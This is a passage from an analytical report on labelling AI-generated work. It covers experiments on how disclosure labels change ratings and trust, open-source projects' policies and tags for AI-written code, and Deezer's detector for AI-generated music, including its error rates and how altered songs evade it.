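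People may also react more strongly when they see both kinds of label. In the research by Zhang and colleagues, another 60 students each rated 80 AI-made paintings, half with an AI label and half with a human name. They rated the paintings with human names 0.63 to 0.92 standard deviations higher, depending on the question. These figures are far larger than Abel and Johnson's 0.28 partly because each student's score averages 40 paintings, which removes much of the random variation and makes the same shift look bigger in standard deviations. Students who see both labels can also guess what the researchers are looking for.

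*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Airbnb hosts that provides better evidence. Believing that AI had written a host's profile lowered people's trust only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Online shops also mix human and AI work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) makes this point about Amazon, where readers can suspect any title. But a mixture can't be necessary for people to penalise AI work, because Abel and Johnson found a penalty with a single story.

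### Trust in people who disclose

A label can also affect what people think of the maker. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments in which some people learned that a professor, a company or a designer had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Disclosing AI use lowered clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%, investors' trust in firms that disclosed it in their advertisements by 18%, and students' trust in professors who used it for grading by 16%. Gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text, didn't prevent the drop.

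In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell whether disclosure of AI use was voluntary or compulsory, and that it fell less among people who like technology. They attribute the fall to a loss of legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done. These experiments measured trust in a person or firm, so they don't show whether the clients liked the designs any less.

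These experiments help to explain why makers don't disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a creator of finance content on Instagram who had used AI to extend images to fit a layout. The creator considered these edits minor, had not disclosed them, and worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

Staying silent is risky, however, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use. Suppose disclosure reduces clients' trust in a designer by 20% and exposure reduces it by 30% (the second figure is invented). A designer who cares only about trust should then disclose only if the chance of exposure is above two in three. A store that rarely checks declarations is therefore asking makers to accept a certain loss of trust to avoid one that is unlikely.

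### What people assume about unlabelled work

When art has no labels, people tend to credit humans with the pieces they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether AI or a person had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were by AI. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged it, 76.6% thought a person had made it, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. After adjustment for each person's general tendency and each picture's general appearance, the gap was 22.1 percentage points, and it was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

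Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed that a person had made it. The organiser had removed pictures with obvious defects, and the participants, who were readers of one blog, are not typical of the public. Even so, people who want to avoid AI art evidently can't rely on their taste to do it.

Labels on some works may also change how people see the rest. When a platform puts warnings on some false claims, people find the claims without warnings more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Similarly, buyers in a shop might take every unlabelled picture for human work.

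Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested for such an effect with 1,354 people and 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI images and half made false claims, in every combination, so an AI label did not indicate whether a claim was true. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and the last group saw a third of the images wrongly labelled or missing a label they needed.

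People recognised false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labelled (84.9%) than when they weren't (82.1%). But people who saw labels were more likely than those who didn't to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false. They seem to have treated the label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth.

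These were news claims, so the effect may not carry over to art. An earlier study of headlines, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no effect on unlabelled items. If the effect does carry over to art, it would be a serious problem for stores that rely on self-declaration, where many unlabelled works contain AI-generated material. A note explaining the policy might not help, since Mitrevska and colleagues report that the implied truth effect persists despite such explanations.

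Even correct labels don't end suspicion. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 48.9% thought that some human-made images had been labelled as AI by mistake. There were no such images, but the questions were suggestive. Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content as well, which would leave people less to guess about.

### Prejudice or information?

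If readers rate a novel lower once they learn that AI wrote it, they may be prejudiced and find the same prose flat because of the label. Labels would then hurt the makers of equally good work and spoil readers' enjoyment for no reason. But readers may also have learned something they care about, as they would if they found out that the author of a moving war memoir had made it up. In that case, the lower rating is appropriate because the label has told them something relevant to their judgment.

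Both explanations predict lower ratings, so the basic experiment can't distinguish them. Haverals and Martin instead asked about qualities that don't depend on who made the work, such as whether a passage is a good sonnet. The labels still changed people's choices, which looks like prejudice. But the human label named Queneau, and readers may have deferred to him because he was a famous writer and the exercises were his own. The researchers tested the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" only on AI models, which also favoured work with a human label.

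Other results fit the information explanation better. De Rooij found the largest effect on meaning, which plausibly depends on who made a picture and why, and smaller effects on perception. Among the people in Abel and Johnson's experiment who said they would have paid more for human writing, 63.9% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason and 32.5% gave ethical or environmental concerns about AI. A reader can hold these views and still think that the AI story is excellent. But 81.1% said that human writing is more meaningful, which could reflect either explanation. The same people rated the story as more predictable when they believed that AI had written it, although the text was equally predictable under both labels.

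In Abel and Johnson's experiment, even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. This might suggest that people don't really care who wrote a story. It is also hard to reconcile with the prejudice explanation, because readers who truly thought the story was worse should have offered less for its ending. Perhaps some of the penalty appears only in what readers say about a story.

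The experiment may also have been too small to detect the difference. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If ratings affect offers at that rate, the AI label should have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents, which is less than the margin of error of around 2 cents. Abel and Johnson also asked for offers in the middle of the story, when readers already wanted to know how it ended, but someone who avoids AI fiction on principle would have decided before starting to read.

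Part of the penalty may come from a misunderstanding rather than from prejudice or accurate information. In the headline study, people trusted labelled headlines less because the label led them to assume, wrongly, that AI had written the whole text. Clearer wording could correct that assumption.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to let people choose between human and AI works at different prices before reading them, then ask separately how good the work was and whether they were glad to have it. They could also show participants that they had rated the same work higher without a label. Someone who had been prejudiced might then want to withdraw the lower rating, while someone who cares about human authorship could agree that the work is just as good and still not want it. None of the experiments described here did this. Chen and colleagues mention one in which people rated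 a picture blind and then lowered their ratings after learning that AI had made it, but that alone doesn't show why they changed their minds. Their own survey didn't separate opinions about quality from a preference for human authorship either.

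## Open-source software: projects that ban, tag or accept AI-written code

The people in those experiments could read the story or look at the painting before they judged it. Most people who install a program never see its code and couldn't judge it if they did, so they depend more on what others tell them. Open-source software is a good place to see what users could learn from a label, because its licences let anyone read, change and share the code, and its developers argue in public about whether to accept AI-written code and whether to record where it came from. Each project has maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept.

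### Why someone might avoid AI-written software

AI-written code can contain mistakes that let attackers in, and so can human-written code. A user worried about security can't learn from a label whether a particular program has such mistakes, but testing or expert review might find them.

Maintenance is a related worry, because programs need repairs for years and whoever makes them has to understand the code. The developers of Debian, a widely used Linux system, debated AI-assisted contributions in February 2026. In the mailing-list thread *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Arian Ott objected that such contributions could make Debian less stable, and added that Debian could be running in nuclear power plants. But a power plant's engineers would want test results and a competent person to call whether or not AI wrote the code. An AI label is at best a hint that nobody understands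 the program, and it would mislead if a careful programmer had used AI and checked everything.

Testing is less help with doubts about licences. An AI model may reproduce code from its training material whose licence forbids the new use. In the United States, nobody can claim copyright in purely AI-generated output, and open-source licences rest on copyright. The Linux kernel's licence, the GPL, obliges anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms, and developers rely on copyright to enforce that. A record of which parts AI wrote would help, mostly for companies that redistribute the code, and their lawyers.

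Other people object to AI on principle, as some players do. One forum user who wanted no AI-written code at all compared this to how other people insist on running only software with a free licence. Testing cannot answer that objection, because it applies even to a flawless program if AI wrote it. This user needs a label or a project that bans AI-written code.

### A ban, a tag and a responsible person

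*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular open-source projects, reports that 83.3% of AI policies permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. This conflicts with Posch (2026), who writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Many projects have no written policy. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports only 118 written policies among 1,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

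Gentoo, a Linux system whose users often build programs from source code, has one of the best-known bans. In April 2024 its council voted unanimously to forbid any contribution created with the assistance of AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). The council said it could reconsider if someone makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. The phrase "with the assistance of" is so broad that a programmer who asks a chatbot what an error message means and then writes the correction himself could arguably break the rule.

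The NetBSD operating system treats AI output as a licensing problem. Its guidelines, quoted in the bug report *misc/58260* (2024), already barred developers from adding "tainted" code, meaning code they might have no right to distribute. NetBSD now presumes that anything from a large language model is tainted, and developers need written approval from the project's core team before adding it. Neither Gentoo's announcement nor NetBSD's rule mentions a tool for detecting AI-written code, and both projects rely on contributors to comply.

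Fedora, another Linux system, allows AI-assisted contributions. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) says contributors must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes from a tool "without changes". They should disclose other uses where that might be useful, but needn't mention routine grammar or spelling corrections. Contributors who rework the output can therefore avoid the duty to disclose, whereas Amazon requires a declaration for AI-generated text even after substantial edits.

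Fedora recommends putting the disclosure in the commit message, a note that programmers attach to each change they save. For the program that renames holiday photographs, such a message might look like this:

```
Author: Ana Petrova

Handle photographs that have no date

Scanned photographs often lack a date, which made the
program stop. Use the date of the file instead.

Assisted-by: ChatGPTv5
```

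The last line is the tag. Reviewers who see it know to look for mistakes that AI models tend to make, and anyone with a copy of the project's history can search for it later. Someone who installs the program normally sees only a name, a description and a version number, and that version may combine thousands of changes, each with its own message. A website could count the tags and show users the total, but the count would be of little use unless contributors tagged consistently.

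LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers (programs that turn source code into instructions a machine can run), makes contributors responsible for the AI-written code they submit. Its AI Tool Use Policy lets them use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. The policy also asks them to label substantial amounts of generated content, to help reviewers and not to record which parts of LLVM came from AI.

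LLVM adopted the rule after a rise in low-value AI-assisted contributions during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem across 67 prominent projects. AI has made code easier to write but not easier to review, and volunteers do much of the reviewing. Most of these policies exist to protect maintainers' time, which explains why so few of them produce anything a user can see.

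### How Linux lost its tag

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most servers. Its developers reached a rough agreement in late 2025 that a person must answer for every change and that contributors should disclose their tools. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin promised to document the agreement, without committing to enforce it. The document, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, asked for an "Assisted-by" tag.

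At first the tag had to name the model. In July, Brauner (2026) replaced the name with "LLM" (large language model) in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, because naming products gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Ryabitsev (2026), replying to that change, suggested recording the kind of help instead, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would have given readers much more information than a yes or no. But the September version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* shows only the plain "LLM", optionally followed by specialised analysis tools.

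Also in July, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that the data were flawed because many people ignored it, and he questioned what the data were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, defended the tag because it helped reviewers decide how to approach a change. Someone else in the same discussion asked how much help should count, which nobody had settled before asking thousands of people to use the tag. The possibilities ranged from a model writing the entire change in one go to a person carefully reviewing every line of its output.

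In October Levin himself proposed removing it. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others left the tag out deliberately, so reviewers could conclude very little from a missing tag.

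Some disclosures may also have been lost, because at least one maintainer was removing the tags before adding changes to the kernel, as someone noted in a reply to Brauner. Contributors also had a reason not to disclose AI use, because *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which still applies, lets maintainers reject AI-generated work outright or review it later than other work. The designers who lose clients' trust by disclosing have a similar reason to say nothing.

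Kroah-Hartman changed his mind and supported removing the tag, and by early November the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentioned it. A person must still review all AI-generated code, confirm that its licence is acceptable, sign it off and take full responsibility. Contributors are still supposed to explain where their code came from. The guidelines cover a single function written by a chatbot, and even a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand. They exempt spelling corrections, automatic renaming and the completion of common patterns.

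The place for disclosing AI use has changed. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the news site LWN that the maintainers wanted the disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes, and saw no need to keep it in the permanent log. Reviewers read the cover letter, but a user who later wanted to work out how much of Linux came from AI would have to search the mailing-list archives, where each contributor may describe AI use differently.

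LPAR objects that without the tags nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux are human-written, and so nobody will be able to enforce the GPL in the United States. That goes too far, because the official guidance that LPAR quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and programmers wrote a great deal of Linux before coding assistants existed. The tags would also have been poor evidence, because most AI users omitted them. But the worry is reasonable for a new program that a chatbot wrote from one prompt, because it may have no human-written part for a licence to protect.

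Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, dismisses restrictions on AI tools. According to Linuxiac, he sarcastically suggested that developers should also give up compilers to prove that they understand their programs. The comparison is only partly fair, because a compiler translates what a programmer has specified, while a language model also fills in what the programmer left unspecified, and a reviewer would want to check those additions. Torvalds's main point, that competence matters more than tools, fits what maintainers need to know, but it doesn't help users who object to AI regardless of the programmer's competence.

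Posch reports that kernel developers secured a budget to check each proposed change with several of the most advanced AI models, hoping that one model will catch another's fabrications. In the July discussion, Carvalho Chehab (2026) thought that bad AI-written changes were recognisable by their style and that a review bot might flag them more reliably than a tag. Because such a bot looks for faults, it would let good AI-written code through. That is fine for maintainers but doesn't help people who want to avoid AI-written code.

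### Labels for people who install programs

Few labels for AI-written code are aimed at users. Itch.io has a separate tag for such code, but Valve's AI disclosure form exempts coding tools, and the European Union's labelling rules leave out source code.

GNOME, a desktop for Linux, is stricter about extensions, small add-ons that change how the desktop looks or behaves. In December 2025 its developers added a rule against AI-generated extensions to the guidelines for its official directory. Reviewers read the code before an extension appears there, and they must reject work with signs of AI, such as calls to functions that don't exist or comments that read like instructions to a chatbot. Developers may use AI to learn or to complete lines of code if they can explain the result. These checks catch careless work, but a tidy AI-written extension would probably pass.

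Volunteers have also tried to keep public lists of open-source projects that use AI-written code. The Register reported in January 2026 that the creator of one such list, OpenSlopware, had taken it down after harassment, though other people had already copied it. The easiest evidence to find is a public tag, policy or remark by a developer, so projects that disclose AI use are more likely to be listed than those whose contributors use it without saying so.

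Lacking better information, some people treat a ban on AI contributions as a label for the whole system. In the forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a user described installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD, a related system, adopted a disappointing AI policy. This is sensible, but a ban may not cover all the software in a system. Gentoo's ban applies to contributions to Gentoo itself. Heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* explains that it doesn't extend to programs whose own developers use AI. Gentoo packages the Linux kernel, so someone who moved to Gentoo to avoid AI-written code and installed Linux 7.3 would get about 1,850 changes with an AI tag and an unknown number of AI-assisted changes without one. NetBSD's ban covers more because its developers maintain their own kernel, though its users also install programs from elsewhere.

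Developers who object to AI-written code in a project can leave and start a fork, a separate version of a program built from the same code. Contributors to GZDoom, a modern engine for the old shooting game *Doom*, did this in a dispute over AI code and transparency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot*. A fork can preserve a version without the disputed code, but only while someone maintains it.

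### Why nobody can sort the code afterwards

Code contains fewer clues to whether a person or an AI made it than a novel or a painting does. If ten programmers each write a command that sorts photographs by date, several will write the same line, and so will a chatbot. Many projects also run formatting software that gives all code the same spacing and layout, which removes some of the habits that might have identified an author.

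Most code also has several authors. A model may draft a function, a programmer may rewrite half of it, and a colleague may repair it a year later with a different model. The tag on the first change then no longer describes the function. Even when code is first written, it can be hard to say what counts as AI use. A participant in LLVM's discussion *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* asked whether programmers should disclose that they had read a search engine's AI summary instead of opening the manual.

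A program may also run AI-written code through its dependencies, the other people's programs it needs in order to work. Ana's photograph program might contain 200 lines of her own, but it calls a library to read dates from image files, and that library may call others. Even if she typed every line of her program herself, she would have to investigate perhaps dozens of projects before she could say that no AI-written code runs when someone uses it.

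Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, found that existing tools for detecting AI-written code performed poorly and did not work well enough on new kinds of code to be practical. Their own best model scored about 83 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses AI-written code or wrongly flags human-written code.

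A detector could get that score on a test with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written functions (short pieces of code that each do one job) by flagging 83% of the AI-written ones and 17% of the human-written ones. In a project with 100 AI-written functions and 900 human-written ones, it would flag 83 AI-written functions and 153 human-written ones, so humans would have written nearly two-thirds of the flagged code functions. Detectors may have improved since 2024, but the models that write the code have improved too.

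False flags are a bigger problem in large programs. Suppose a much better detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written functions. If its mistakes were independent, it would still flag at least one function in about 87% of human-written programs with 200 functions. A store that labelled every program with any suspected AI code would mislabel most human-written programs of that size. It could label only programs with at least, say, a fifth of their functions flagged, but it would then miss programs with less AI-written code than that.

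Detectors are more useful for estimates about many programs at once, because researchers can measure a detector's average error and correct for it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub at the end of 2024. That is three times the share of changes that developers tagged in Linux 7.3 almost two years later. The figures measure different things in different projects, so the gap doesn't measure concealment, but it is consistent with the kernel developers' suspicion that most AI use went untagged.

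### Is AI-written code worse?

If AI-written code were reliably worse, a label would help even users who don't care how a program was made. In an early test of security, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete 1,689 programs in situations where security mistakes are easy to make. About 40% of the results were vulnerable. The researchers chose those situations for their risk and didn't test human programmers on them, so the figure doesn't show that people would have done better.

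In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. This is a good reason to insist on review by someone else, but the result may not apply to the models that programmers use now, which are far stronger than the assistant in the experiment.

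More recent evidence from a workplace is more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise. If AI had filled the company's software with obvious faults, that share should have risen.

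Reverts are a crude measure, though, because developers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Twice as many changes with the same share reverted also means twice as many reverts, so users could meet more faults even if the average change was no worse. The developers were also employees whose company had a process for checking their work, so the result is weak evidence about a stranger's program that no person has read.

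Taken together, the studies don't support using an AI label as a warning about quality. Who reviewed the code, and how well, probably matters more than who wrote it. The LLVM maintainers' complaints about a flood of poor contributions don't contradict this, because they were about people who submitted AI output without checking it. For users worried about security or maintenance, a label showing whether a competent person had reviewed the program would be more useful, although somebody would have to verify that claim as well.

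### When the answer is nearly always yes

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. An AI company has strong reasons to use its own model heavily and to advertise that use, so the figure isn't typical. But if other companies approach it, a label that only marks whether a program contains AI-written code will apply to all their programs.

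Users would learn almost nothing from such a label that they hadn't already assumed. A program that experienced engineers had planned, tested and reviewed would carry the same label as one generated in an afternoon by somebody who never looked at the code. Ryabitsev's more detailed tag would distinguish some of these cases, since it records whether AI helped with the design, the code or the tests. Few users would want to read thousands of these tags, so someone would have to summarize them in a line or two on the download page.

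People who object to AI on principle would do better, as on Steam, to look for developers who publicly promise that they used none. Because programs have so many dependencies, developers would also have to state which code the promise covers. NetBSD's rule is fairly close to such a promise. It specifies which code it applies to, makes whoever adds that code responsible for complying, and requires written approval for exceptions, but users still have to trust that contributors follow it.

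## Deezer: a music service that labels songs with its own detector

Detectors work far better on music than on code, because most music generators leave a faint, regular pattern in the sound, whatever the tune. The French streaming service Deezer uses that pattern to label songs without asking the people who upload them.

### What happens to a flagged song

Deezer has scanned new music for AI-generated tracks since January 2025. It added tags that June, announcing that every album with fully AI-generated tracks would carry one (Deezer, 2025). Listeners can still search for and play tagged albums, but Deezer's software doesn't recommend their songs and its editors leave them out of playlists.

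Tagged songs can still earn royalties on Deezer, which withholds payment only for streams it judges fraudulent, typically plays by bots. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). Under that system, someone can upload thousands of generated songs, have bots play each one a few times, and take money that would have gone to other musicians. An American pleaded guilty to an $8 million fraud of this kind (The Next Web, 2026).

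In July 2026, Deezer (2026) said it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. It was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 20,000 when it began tagging them. On peak days in June, they made up more than half of all new music, but they accounted for 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

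If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI songs makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Deezer attributes the low share to its recommendations, which leave these songs out, so the share doesn't show that listeners reject them.

Listeners have not been able to hide tagged music from search results. In October 2026, Deezer promised to add a switch before the end of the year that will remove AI-generated tracks and albums from search, along with the artists behind them (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

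### Can listeners tell?

The blind test that 97% of people failed was part of a 2025 survey by Deezer and Ipsos of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard the two AI songs and the human recording and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated (Deezer, 2025).

In later announcements, Deezer says that 97% "couldn't tell the difference". That is too strong if one wrong answer out of three counted as failing, as seems likely. Still, only 3% of participants passed, while random guessing would get all three tracks right 12.5% of the time. Participants probably did worse than chance because they took the AI songs for human ones. But three tracks are a very small sample, and other songs might have been easier.

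In a second survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one such track in nearly 57% of them.

These were different groups of people, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. A large library, like a large program, also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. A detector that wrongly flags one human track in 10,000 will flag at least one song in almost 10% of libraries made up of 1,000 human tracks. Deezer's published error rate is lower than one in 10,000, so most of the 57% probably did have AI music.

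People who use other services can check their playlists with a free scanner that Deezer (2026) launched in June. A reviewer for TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* tried it and learned that 1% of her music on Tidal was AI-generated, but she would have had to switch to Deezer to find out which tracks. Quicksilver, a University of Chicago browser extension inspired by Deezer's research, checks songs without sending the audio anywhere, according to UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?*.

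### The pattern in the sound

Many generators make a song in two stages. One part composes the song in a compressed code, and a decoder turns that code into sound. The code has far fewer values per second than a sound file needs, so the decoder has to stretch it, often by inserting zeros between the values and then smoothing the result.

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Deezer's researchers explain how inserting zeros affects a signal's spectrum, which shows how much energy the signal has at each frequency. The zeros create copies of the spectrum at regular intervals. Signals inside a generator tend to have a spike at zero frequency, so the copies produce a row of evenly spaced spikes, and the smoothing rarely removes them all.

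If one layer of a decoder receives 1,000 values per second and inserts seven zeros after each, giving 8,000, the spikes fall at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. The highest frequency that 8,000 values per second can represent is 4,000 hertz. In general, a layer that receives *f* values per second and stretches them by a factor of *k* leaves spikes at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on up to *kf*/2. Each later layer copies the spikes from the earlier ones. Encodec, a decoder used in the generator MusicGen, has layers that stretch the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 altogether. This produces 161 spikes, which most listeners can't hear.

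The positions of the spikes depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on. The researchers trained one decoder four times, using three music collections and, for one of them, two random starting points. The spikes appeared in the same places every time. A company therefore can't remove them by training on better recordings, but it can move them by changing the design.

The detector is simple. It averages the spectrum over the whole song, which blurs the notes into a smooth slope, then subtracts the slope to leave the spikes. It calculates a score by adding up the energy at different frequencies, using weights it learned from examples. In tests it correctly passed 99.97% of human tracks and caught every song from the versions of two popular generators, Suno and Udio, that it had trained on. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues note in *AI-Music Detection* that the detector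 Deezer uses has additional, unpublished layers.

If most of the human examples used to train a detector were classical and most of the AI examples were rap, it might learn to recognise classical music instead of AI music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Music Detection and its Challenges*, avoided this problem by running 25,000 human recordings through nine decoder settings. Each copy had the same music and file quality as the original, so the decoder's traces were almost the only difference the detector could learn. Their detector was 99.8% accurate, and it also recognised 99.9% of snippets from songs that MusicGen had generated from scratch.

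### New generators, altered songs and mixtures

A detector that looks for known patterns can miss a generator that leaves a new one. The simple detector in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* was tested on versions of Suno and Udio that it had not been trained on. It caught 99.9% of songs from the Suno version, which was an older one, but only 39.8% from the Udio version. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio had changed its design between versions. Deezer can add a new generator to its detector once it has examples, but until then listeners may hear that generator's songs without a label. The researchers compare this constant updating to that of antivirus software.

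Detectors can miss AI songs even from generators they have already learned. *IncrementDET* (2026) presents a detector that can learn new generators as they appear. With the false positive rate set at 1%, it found 90.8% of the tracks from twelve generators it had learned. The paper also describes a growing problem with the examples of human music. Detectors need recent examples to keep up with musical styles, but recent collections are the most likely to contain AI songs uploaded as human.

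Uploaders can also alter an AI song so that the detector misses it. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, detection of the Encodec copies fell from almost 100% to about 1%. Adding noise or compressing the file more heavily also made the detector miss many copies. But it still correctly identified at least 99% of the human recordings after each change. The detector seems to label every song as human unless it finds a familiar pattern, so these changes make it miss AI songs rather than mislabel human ones.

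*The AI music arms race* (2025) reports that a commercial detector was "easily fooled" when the researchers resampled the audio to 22.05 kHz, half the rate of a CD. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) identify the detector as IRCAM Amplify's in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. They worked with Deezer on a defence against one common way of disguising AI-generated music, changing its speed.

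Playing a song 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%. Spikes at 5,000 and 10,000 hertz move to 5,500 and 11,000, which changes the distance between them. On a logarithmic scale, both move by the same amount, log 1.1, so the pattern shifts without changing shape. The new detector slides a stored pattern across the spectrum until it finds the best fit. On songs from Suno v5 at altered speeds, it scored 98.6 out of 100 on F1, the measure used for code detectors, while the earlier Deezer method scored 67.5 even after training on altered songs. The new detector still scored only 27.9 when the pitch changed but the length did not, though a different threshold might help. It also needs retraining for every generator beyond the three it was trained on.

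Songs that mix human and AI parts raise questions about what Deezer's label means, as well as how accurate it is. In its announcements, Deezer says it tags "fully" AI-generated music, but Manuel Moussallam, its head of research, told TechRadar that the company can't really say it detects only such songs. The software measures how strong the traces of AI generation are. It can't determine whether they come from the voice or the instruments, or whether a person wrote the lyrics.

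Afchar and colleagues trained their software to flag human performances that had passed through an AI decoder, so a musician who cleans up her own recording with a tool built on a similar decoder could plausibly trigger it. The software would not flag a band's performance of a song written by a chatbot. Afchar and colleagues also warn that a score of 60% does not mean AI made 60% of the song. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) instead estimates what proportion of a mixture's stems (its individual vocal and instrumental parts) are AI-generated, and Moussallam says Deezer is also working on stem-by-stem detection.

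Listeners care about these differences. In the 2026 survey, 54% considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Eighty per cent wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, but Deezer can't yet label the two separately.

### How many labels are wrong?

As with code, the share of a detector's labels that are wrong depends on how much of the music it checks is AI-generated. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The French sound research institute IRCAM reports 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives for IRCAM Amplify's detector.

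The table applies these rates to 100,000 tracks. It uses the highest false positive rate consistent with each organisation's figures, and treats IRCAM's 99% as the share of AI tracks its detector catches.

| Detector | AI tracks among 100,000 | Correct AI labels | Wrong AI labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 50,000 | 49,900 | 5 | 0.01% |
| Deezer | 1,000 | 998 | 10 | 1% |
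| IRCAM | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| IRCAM | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |

On a peak day, close to half the tracks Deezer receives are AI-generated. A distributor whose musicians rarely use AI might have a collection with only 1,000 AI tracks. A detector with 1% false positives would be wrong about half the songs it labelled in that collection, even though its error rates were the same as on Deezer's tracks.

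Deezer's error rates are low enough for a filter if they hold in practice. But the company can measure misses only on songs that it knows are AI-generated, so the figure of 2 in 1,000 is weak evidence of how often it misses songs from generators it hasn't identified. The false positive rate depends on which songs count as human-made, which is harder to decide for songs that mix human and AI work.

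If Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks a day, even one mistake in 10,000 means nine wrongly flagged tracks a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. Deezer says it reduces errors further by tagging whole albums, presumably because several tracks give it more evidence than one, but that wouldn't help a musician who releases a single.

### What a wrongly flagged musician needs

A musician whose song is wrongly tagged loses all recommendations and, once the new switch arrives, will be hidden from the search results of everyone who uses it. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, and Billboard uses it to identify AI songs in its charts, so the same mistake could affect a song outside Deezer.

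Dugelay and colleagues argue that a detector's score should support a human decision and not trigger penalties on its own. Musicians can appeal when a song is flagged. For example, Ditto Music, a distributor that delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, asks for an established social media presence, live footage or press coverage, and for evidence of how the musician made the song, such as project or session files (*My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*).

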